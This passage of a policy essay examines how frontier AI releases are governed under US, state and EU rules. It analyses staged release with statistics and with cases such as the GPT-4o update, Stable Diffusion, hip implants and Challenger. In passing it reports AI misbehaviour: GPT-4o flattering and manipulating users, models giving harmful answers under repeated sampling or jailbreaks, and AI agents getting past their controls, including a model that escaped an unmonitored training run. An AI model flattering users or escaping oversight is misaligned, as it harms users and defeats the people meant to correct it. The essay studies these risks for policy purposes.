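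Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly warned that the government's role in choosing trusted partners under the order could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. A developer deciding whether to join the review has to consider these risks, which don't depend on how its model performs in the tests.

Some companies may cooperate for reasons other than fear. On the day the order came out, OpenAI called for a binding national framework in which CAISI would test the most powerful models before release, so it may have submitted Astra willingly. The Decoder pointed out that such a rule would also suit OpenAI's business, because large companies can afford reviews more easily than small ones. Anthropic objected to the suspension, but wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process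 set out in law.

In June, there was no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak has to be before somebody acts. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. The scale could be useful to officials, but the developers writing it have an obvious interest in where the threshold for a recall is set.

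### The White House Accord

On September 29, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, and CAISI has since changed its name to match.

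Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) listed four layers of control:

- controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and attempts by a model to enter other systems
- an internal team to make sure that those controls work
- an outside auditor to check them independently
- an independent committee of the board to read the audit reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

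The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

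Under these dates, an auditor could start work a month before the company has to have any minimum standards to audit against. Each company can write these internal standards itself, and it will also choose and pay its auditor. The Accord's controls apply throughout training and deployment, but in the published descriptions no signatory has promised to hold back a model until the auditor is satisfied.

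There is no formal way to enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, might apply some indirect pressure. It is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company publicly claimed to follow the Accord and did not, the FTC could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive. But it would be punishing the false claim, so a company that described an unsafe release honestly might go unpunished.

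Other federal steps since September have been voluntary too. In October, federal agencies issued ten practices for developers whose AI agents get past their controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One is to confirm that the problem is contained before agents resume work. In August, OpenAI wrote its own rules for such pauses.

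Congress has not made government reviews mandatory. On 29 September, the day of the Accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have done so. The Congressional Research Service listed other proposals, including a House bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. De Mooy described that draft as combining transparency duties, independent audits and security tests. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists suggested ways to strengthen the June order.

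### California and the states that followed

State laws are more binding than the federal measures, but they let developers set most of the standards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains it as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify it.

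The heaviest duties fall on developers that have more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and explains how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to one million dollars for a violation.

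California's Act treats a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. That threshold is much lower than the one for severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 makes it harder for a developer to quietly ignore a promise it has published, but still lets the developer weaken that promise publicly. If Alder's framework committed it to 990 refusals and it released the model with only 970, the state could take Alder to court. Alder could still change the figure if it published the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

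Ziosi and colleagues warn that much depends on choices California has yet to make, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models. Without that capacity, California would face the usual problem with management-based regulation, which is that checking whether a plan exists is easier than judging whether it is good.

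Two other California proposals from 2025 concern who does the checking. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Certification was optional, so a developer could release a model without it. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct, but it set no standard for the models.

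SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to Ziosi and colleagues. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further and banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban disappeared after the governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Although "unreasonable" is vague, the ban would have given a court some basis for deciding that a model should not have been released, even if the developer's plan allowed it.

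### The European Union

European law goes further on enforcement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. These developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

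The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives a procedure for deciding. Signing it is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way. A signatory writes a safety framework and defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do. It also decides in advance which tiers are acceptable. It then assesses the model and may release it only if the risks fall within those limits. By the time the model goes on the market, the signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision. The office does not have to approve the report before the launch.

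The Code also covers changes to a model already on the market. The developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or more computing time per answer. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and report before users get the changed model. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months, even without such grounds. The US federal order has no equivalent rule.

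The need for a new report still depends on the developer's own view of its earlier reasoning. A developer who wrongly believes an update has changed little can release it without a new report, and the AI Office may learn of the mistake only afterwards.

### Rules about plans and rules about results

The table lists what each arrangement requires at release, then applies the three questions to each. It includes the export controls on Fable 5 because they affected a release more than any of the measures designed to regulate releases.

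| Instrument | What is due at release? | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | Who can stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | NSA director decides which models are covered; any standard for passing is secret | Federal agencies | Developer |
| Export controls, as used on Fable 5 | Nothing known in advance | Commerce Department, case by case | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
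| White House Accord | No step tied to release | Developer | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | Developer |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A published framework and a report on the model | Developer, in its framework | State authorities | Developer, though the state can seek penalties |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Nothing, unless the developer wants certification | Private certifying body | The same body | Developer |
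| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A completed risk assessment and a report to the AI Office | Developer, in its framework | AI Office, with outside evaluators in some cases | Developer; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |

None of these instruments sets a public, fixed result like the 990 refusals in the Alder example. The NSA's secret threshold may well be a number, but it determines which models the government examines, and a developer can still sell a model that crosses it. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code of Practice are mostly management-based rules, because they require a developer to write a plan and follow it. The Accord describes similar planning but does not require it.

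Suppose Alder's own framework required its model to refuse at least 900 of 1,000 requests, and an independent assessor found that it refused 910. Alder could launch in California as long as it published its framework and its report. It could also launch in Europe, although the Commission might later reject its reasoning and demand a recall. In Washington, it could skip the review, but the Commerce Department might still consider 90 failures in 1,000 a national security matter.

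## Does releasing in small steps keep the risk small?

No American or European law sets how many requests Alder's model must refuse, so the case for letting Alder launch it rests largely on releasing in small steps. The developer is supposed to learn enough from each stage to make the next one safe. Whether this works depends on how much the developer can learn from a trial without incidents, and on how the risk changes over a long series of releases.

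### What a clean trial establishes

Suppose Alder's trial customers have used the model in 10,000 sessions without an incident. The true incident rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that the trial avoided incidents by luck. If each session has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of getting through all 10,000 without one is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0003. So Alder can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

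Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. Drug researchers use it when no patient in a study has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, researchers who saw no harm cannot conclude that a drug causes none. They have to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how carefully anyone looked for harm.

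A popular model may handle a billion sessions, and at a rate of three in 10,000, 300,000 of them would end in an incident. This is an upper limit and the real number could be far smaller, but Alder can't rule out 300,000 based on its trial. To lower the limit to 1,000 incidents in a billion sessions, Alder would need 3 million trial sessions without an incident. Lowering it to one would take 3 billion, which is more sessions than the release itself would have.

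Language models do fail this rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, built from its most probable words, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 varied answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6 to 63.9 per cent, and Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, rose from 0.3 to 17.9. An AI judge scored the answers, and over 10,000 attempts even occasional mistakes would raise these figures. But the same judge produced the much lower figure for Olmo-3, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the 74 per cent.

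A developer can estimate how often such failures happen before customers run into them. Angell and colleagues make a version of the model that misbehaves more often by altering its internal activity as it runs. They then weight each of its answers by how likely the original model was to produce it. This lets them estimate a harm rate of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates instead. It measures how likely each request in a small test set is to draw a bad answer, fits a curve to the ten riskiest, and extends it to a much larger number of requests. Of its misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts are useful, but they cover at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and going from 10,000 sessions to a billion is a hundred-thousandfold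 increase. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, and a wider release usually brings in different people.

### The leak of Stable Diffusion

The limit of 3 in 10,000 holds only if the trial users resemble the later ones, the sessions are independent, and somebody notices every harm. The limit protects people only if the developer can also undo the next stage if it goes badly. Stability AI's release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the summer of 2022 shows how easily these conditions can fail.

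Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a first stage in which approved researchers could get the model's weights. More than 10,000 beta testers were already using the model to make 1.7 million images a day. If a full day had passed without a particular kind of harmful image, the rule of three would have put its rate below 2 in a million, a limit few developers could establish so quickly.

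It would have been misleading, though, because the images were not independent. Each tester made about 170 a day, and someone who doesn't want to make a fake nude picture of a colleague won't make one in 170 attempts. If the danger depends mainly on who is using the model, the sample is the 10,000 testers, and the limit goes back up to 3 in 10,000 people. Alder's evidence is weaker still if its 10,000 clean sessions all came from the same fifty customers, because the rule then shows only that at most about 6 per cent of such customers would misuse the model.

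The beta testers also differed from some of the people who used the model later. The trade publication ActuIA reported that after the weights leaked, people, particularly on the forum 4chan, used them to generate nude images. Stability AI had packaged the model with a filter for unwanted images, but users could disable it. People who intend to misuse a model have good reason to stay out of a trial, where the company may be watching, or to behave until it ends. Stability AI would not have learned much about them by adding more beta testers of the usual kind.

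Even well-meaning new users can change the rate of harmful answers by wording their requests differently. Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Stability AI could not recall the leaked weights, and on 22 August it published the model for everyone to download (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The company updated the model in July 2023 to stop it producing some of the most objectionable images. But Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion* notes that people could easily remove the new protections or build applications on the older versions.

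A stage is useful because it gives the developer time to find problems. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. Stability AI had always meant to publish the weights, so the leak only made them public sooner, but it left the company 12 days to look for problems first.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had the opposite experience in April 2025. It reversed its release within days, but it had not recognised the harm during its trial.

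On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

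OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease. It relied on the test results, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought that the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the experts.

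In this trial, the harm appeared as success because people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them. A larger A/B test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident. The rule of three didn't help either, because it requires a count of incidents and OpenAI measured approval instead.

OpenAI's choice was not absurd at the time, since a company that stopped every launch because a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when it can't measure them well and the A/B test looks good.

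The quick withdrawal is also evidence for keeping a model on the developer's own servers. OpenAI could restore the old version for everyone, although it could not take back advice that people had already received and perhaps acted on.

OpenAI's explanation also suggests that small changes can cause problems in combination. The update included several, among them a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

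### How acceptable steps add up

The same thing can happen over a series of releases. Developers often judge a new model by comparing it with the last one. OpenAI, for example, released the full GPT-2 partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Suppose Alder allows each release to carry up to 10 per cent more risk than the one before. After *n* releases, the risk could be 1.1^*n* times the original, which is 2.6 times after 10 releases and 6.7 times after 20. Nobody at Alder would have been asked whether to accept the total increase.

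Alder's test would barely detect each increase. The current model complies with 30 of 1,000 requests for attack code. A model with 10 per cent more risk would comply with about 33, but chance alone can easily change the result by five from one set of requests to another. The engineers could honestly report no significant difference each time. But if each release were 10 per cent riskier than the last, the model would comply with about 78 requests after 10 releases and about 200 after 20.

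Risk does not have to rise in this way. A new model can be safer than the old one; GPT-6 Astra, for example, was better than its predecessor at resisting trick requests. Increases and decreases in risk will roughly cancel out if they are equally common, but not if something keeps pushing risk in one direction, such as growing capability or the wish to please users.

### The ancestry of a hip implant

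US law has allowed companies to sell medical devices based on this kind of comparison since 1976. Under the 510(k) procedure, a company has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The stricter procedure, premarket approval, calls for clinical data on the new device itself. Congress intended high-risk devices to go through premarket approval but temporarily let them use 510(k). In December 2012, 19 types of high-risk device were still going through 510(k).

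One of these was the metal-on-metal hip implant, in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, sold one called the ASR XL. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry from predicate to predicate through 95 devices and more than five decades in a 2013 New England Journal of Medicine article, which a surgery blog quotes at length (*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, 2018). The researchers found that the FDA had cleared the ASR XL in July 2008 without a clinical study, although RAPS (2013), a professional society for regulatory professionals, gives the year as 2005.

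By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13 per cent of these implants needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. Redberg pointed out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that the implants can also release chromium into the blood, with unknown effects. DePuy recalled the ASR XL worldwide in 2010, and by January 2013 nearly 10,000 lawsuits over it were heading for trial.

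When the FDA finds a device substantially equivalent, it concludes only that the device is at least as safe and effective as its predicate. Many predicates had never been assessed themselves, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because they performed badly. A company could cite as a predicate a device that its maker had voluntarily recalled, as long as the FDA had not formally removed it from the market and no court had ruled against it.

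Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how a series of small differences can produce a device that no longer resembles the one for which there was scientific evidence. The ASR XL also combined three features that its maker had justified by comparison with different predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg write that those predicates were supported by clinical trials or a record of safe use, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that many predicates had never been assessed. Either way, nobody had tested the combination in a clinical study before the FDA cleared it, whereas OpenAI had at least tried its combined update on a few users.

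Devices often have long ancestries. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate, but the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Lefkovich and Rothenberg mapped the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, and found 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including one for gauze and sponges.

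They also say that laboratory testing usually contains the risk of small changes, so a long line of predecessors does not in itself make a device dangerous. But outside oversight was not enough in the case of the hip implant. The FDA set the test, checked the result and could refuse clearance, which gives it more routine control than American or European regulators have over the launch of an AI model. The test compared each device with an earlier product, so the FDA could apply it correctly every time and still let the risk grow. The registries found the problem because they compared the ASR XL with hip replacements in general.

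### The Space Shuttle's O-rings

FDA reviewers worked largely from documents, but the engineers responsible for the Space Shuttle's booster rockets could examine the hardware after nearly every flight, because the boosters parachuted into the sea and ships recovered them.

The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, built each booster in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings to hold back the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. They investigated, concluded that enough of the ring remained to make a seal, and recommended flying again.

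In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed what followed and found that the engineers and managers had mostly kept to NASA's rules. When the damage got worse or took a new form, they analysed it, found an explanation and extended the range of damage they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each flight that returned safely made the damage it had suffered look more normal.

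In January 1985, during the coldest launch up to that time, hot gas blew past a primary O-ring. That April, gas burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and began to erode the backup. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it for six flights in a row, according to the presidential commission that later investigated the accident.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), their temperature on the cold flight a year earlier. NASA managers challenged the advice, pointing out that gas had also got past a ring in warm weather, and Thiokol's management withdrew it. The next morning a booster joint failed and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

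Even the engineers who wanted to stop the launch took their limit from an earlier flight. They had no tested minimum temperature for the seal, so they struggled to prove that anything colder than 53 degrees was unsafe.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked the reasoning that had allowed the flights to continue. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Tests had suggested that a ring would fail only when the erosion reached the full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that a safety factor describes how much more than the expected load a structure can carry without damage. If a bridge cracks under its normal traffic, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam.

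The commission gave more weight than Vaughan did to schedule pressure and to the failure to tell NASA's most senior managers about the engineers' objections. These explanations are compatible, since a tight schedule makes it more tempting to accept slightly worse damage, and that temptation is harder to resist when the last flight came home safely.

### When small steps are still better

Supporters of staged release can reply that one large step would be worse, and the arithmetic often supports this. Suppose Alder's model causes an incident in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. A trial of 10,000 sessions has a 37 per cent chance of missing the problem. If Alder then goes straight to a billion sessions, it can expect about 100,000 incidents unless it stops partway. If it goes to 100,000 sessions first, it can expect about ten incidents and is almost certain to have at least one, after which it can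 stop and repair the model.

More generally, if Alder increases the number of sessions tenfold after each stage without incidents, then by the rule of three the next stage should have at most about 30 incidents. Five such steps would take Alder from 10,000 sessions to a billion. OpenAI similarly argues that real-world use helps it find subtle problems that its tests miss.

Releasing in small steps works well if Alder can tolerate ten incidents. It is reasonable to accept ten pieces of bad advice about a spreadsheet to discover a fault, but not ten successful attacks on hospitals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. Even one such incident is too many, so the developer has to find the danger before release.

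Alder also has to leave enough time between steps for harm to appear. ChatGPT's sycophancy became obvious over a weekend, but many of the hip implants took years to fail. During a pause of a few days, like the one OpenAI planned for Astra, a company can notice a surge in complaints but probably not an attack that takes months to prepare.

Small steps lose much of their advantage if they get less scrutiny than one large step would. Several changes that each fall below the threshold for a full review can add up to one that would have required it. A company that brought out a new kind of hip implant would probably have needed a clinical study, but a company that reached the same design through a series of devices, each accepted as equivalent to an earlier one, did not. AI developers can avoid scrutiny in a similar way without intending to. OpenAI publishes its safety testing for big launches,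 but it expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The European Code of Practice also leaves a gap for updates that a developer considers minor.

### What a fixed reference point adds

Suppose Alder keeps the rule that each release may be 10 per cent riskier than the last, but adds a fixed limit: the model may never comply with more than 50 of the 1,000 requests. The model starts at 30 and reaches about 48 after five releases and about 53 after six, so the sixth fails. Because the test is no more precise than before, the sixth or seventh might still pass by chance, or the fifth might fail. But chance errors no longer add up from one release to the next. By the tenth release, at about 78, the model would almost certainly fail, whereas under the old rule Alder could have kept releasing models indefinitely.

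Alder could keep its first model as a fixed point and test every later model against it as well as against its immediate predecessor. This would not require an agreed level of safety, which may not exist for a new technology. The comparison would show managers how far later models had moved from the first, though not whether the first was safe. For this to work, Alder must also keep its old test questions secret, so that later models cannot learn the answers in training, and add new questions as attackers find new methods.

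A limit based on how close a model is to dangerous abilities would be better than one based on how much it has changed since the last release. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a "margin of safety" between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous abilities. In mechanical engineering, critical structures may use fasteners at least four times as strong as needed. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable factor for a language model, and, as with the O-rings, people can claim a margin after the damage has already begun. Still, a developer could set a limit well short of the dangerous ability and require a full review when a model reaches it.

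A fixed limit covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure. It would not have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no test for it. The best warning available was the testers' vague unease, so developers still need people who are free to say that something seems wrong even when every test result is acceptable.

A limit also does not help if the people it is meant to restrain can set it aside. In 1985, NASA had a formal constraint on launches, but the manager responsible for the boosters could waive it. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a developer's engineers or managers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, because the question is partly moral and the rest of society has a stake in the answer.

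## Who is better placed to judge a release, the developer or an outsider?

Few people who study AI policy think that developers should set their own limits alone. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). They disagreed most strongly that AI companies alone should set the thresholds (−1.43 on average). They also disagreed, but less strongly, that governments alone should set them (−0.42). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

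The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. A poll also can't show who is right, and the arguments for leaving the decision to developers are better than those scores suggest.

### What the developer knows

Alder's engineers trained the model, watched it fail and read a month of customer logs. An assessor who brings 1,000 new requests sees only the model's answers to them. Even supporters of oversight accept that the developer's knowledge is a real advantage. Ziosi and colleagues, for example, write that the companies hold much of the technical expertise.

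But a developer can have access to a system without watching it. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped in the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It has since made close monitoring compulsory in its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing they need. A developer short of time or computing power may therefore be tempted to monitor its models less closely, and would then know less about them.

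A defender of internal judgement could point out that OpenAI closed this gap within weeks, and that an assessor without the company's logs might never have noticed it. Both points are probably true, and the second is a good reason to give the assessor the logs.

Some of the relevant knowledge lies outside the company. Alder knows how often its model writes attack code, but an intelligence agency knows more about who is looking for such code, and a hospital knows how long it can treat patients without its computers. A developer also cannot easily compare itself with its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Somebody would need access to internal information from both companies to check that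 claim.

### How quickly a standard ages

A fixed standard can be out of date before officials finish writing it. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its mathematics test for AI, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was now too easy to be useful for measuring further progress. If a legislature had ruled in July 2025 that any model able to solve half the problems needed special approval, the rule would have applied to no model at first, but 14 months later it might have applied to every leading model, however harmless.

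A test can also be wrong from the beginning. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks, which rejected correct solutions. If a law had relied on those problems, a model could have failed despite writing correct code.

However, standards become outdated no matter who writes them. OpenAI's framework still lacked a standard for Critical models when the company needed one for Astra. A developer like Alder can replace an outdated test in a week, while an agency may have to consult the public for months. But Alder can replace a good test just as quickly after its model fails it.

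An agency can avoid some of the problem by specifying the protection it wants but not the exact test. It could require that Alder's model not help strangers break into hospitals, and let an assessor write new test requests for each release. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed seem to have wanted something like this. They agreed that thresholds should be future-proof (1.47), but 32.2 per cent had no view either way on whether thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers. The drawback is that Alder can no longer know in advance exactly what it has to pass.

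### Mistakes that become law

Early rules can entrench mistakes, a risk that forms half of the "evidence dilemma" Ziosi and colleagues see behind California's law. The computing thresholds in European and Californian law may be such a mistake. Schuett and colleagues also analysed a public consultation with 45 participants. Twenty-five objected that computing power is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 that a fixed number soon goes out of date, partly because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. The thresholds could therefore exempt a dangerous model that is small and efficient, and impose duties on a large one that is harmless.

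This mistake would do fairly little harm, though. The thresholds determine whose models get extra scrutiny, and a developer can still sell a harmless model that crosses one. A legislature can also correct a wrong threshold, but nobody can recall a model's weights after they are published.

Supporters of waiting can answer that legislatures are slow to revisit laws, and that established companies may come to like a rule that is harder on smaller competitors. They have a point, but companies also get used to having no rule, and a developer that has built its business on monthly launches will fight a review requirement much harder than one that has yet to launch anything.

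So the worry about lock-in applies most to detailed technical rules, such as a law that names a particular filter. It is a weak objection to a duty to show evidence to an inspector, because that evidence helps legislators correct their other mistakes.

### What delay costs

A review that prevents harm can also delay something useful. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, writes in Townhall that cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year and argues that AI could end these deaths. If he is right, and a review delayed a cure by one month, about 50,000 people would die in that month. Delaying an AI release could rarely prevent that much harm.

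The weak step in the argument is the claim that reviewing a release delays a cure. Most reviews of a new chatbot would not delay medical research by a day, since researchers can use a model before the public does. Thayer himself blames how developers allocate their computing power. He cites an estimate that they use less than 40 per cent of it to run models for users, and he wants them to commit at least 75 per cent.

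Delay causes harm more directly in cybersecurity. A model that finds unknown flaws lets defenders repair them before criminals discover them, and the flaws stay open while defenders wait for the model. In June 2026, a Commerce Department export order caused this kind of delay when it kept Anthropic's partners from using Claude Mythos 5 for defence for two weeks.

Staged release is a partial answer, because a developer can give a model to defenders first and make everyone else wait. An outsider who controls only the step to general access then does little to hinder defence. But it is hard to decide who counts as a defender. Any list of selected users will include large banks but may leave out a rural hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, and they need protection too.

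The timing of the review also matters. The federal review can last 30 days and comes before the trusted partners get the model. If the developer has finished its own tests by then, the review delays the defenders whom the government wants to help.

### Who gains and who pays

This knowledge does not make a developer care about harm to other people. Suppose Alder can release its model now or spend three more months making it safe. Releasing now would earn Alder an extra 200 million dollars and be worth 100 million to its customers. But there is a 2 per cent chance that criminals use the unfinished model in an attack that does 20 billion dollars of damage. Alder is worth 2 billion, so it cannot lose more than that, whatever a court decides.

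| | Alder | Everyone, including Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $200 million | $300 million |
| Loss if the attack happens | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss, at a 2 per cent chance | $40 million | $400 million |
| Expected result | $160 million gain | $100 million loss |

Alder gains on average by releasing a model that leaves people as a whole worse off. If it counts only its own gains and losses, it should release the model whenever the chance of an attack is below 10 per cent. The limit falls to 1.5 per cent if it counts everyone's. When the chance is between those two figures, Alder's engineers can be honest, careful and right about the odds, and the company will still release a model it should have held back.

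Real companies consider more than money, because their managers have consciences and reputations. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though no law required it to. Lawsuits also help by making the developer pay for more of the harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable for damage even when they have met new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But a court can't collect 20 billion dollars from a company worth 2 billion, or bring back the dead. The gap between Alder's interests and everyone else's is widest for the rare, enormous harms that frontier safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

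Anthropic's own plans suggest that competitive pressure affects even a company that worries publicly about safety. On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself plans to try waiting 14 days. The difference may mean little, because a short first trial is a sensible way to learn. But it is also what one would expect if Anthropic thought a longer wait was right and would lose ground by waiting alone.

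### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision soon after it appeared. The provision still seems to apply, since OpenAI judged Astra under the same framework in September 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting the framework.

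The full text adds conditions to that sentence. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did and judged that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

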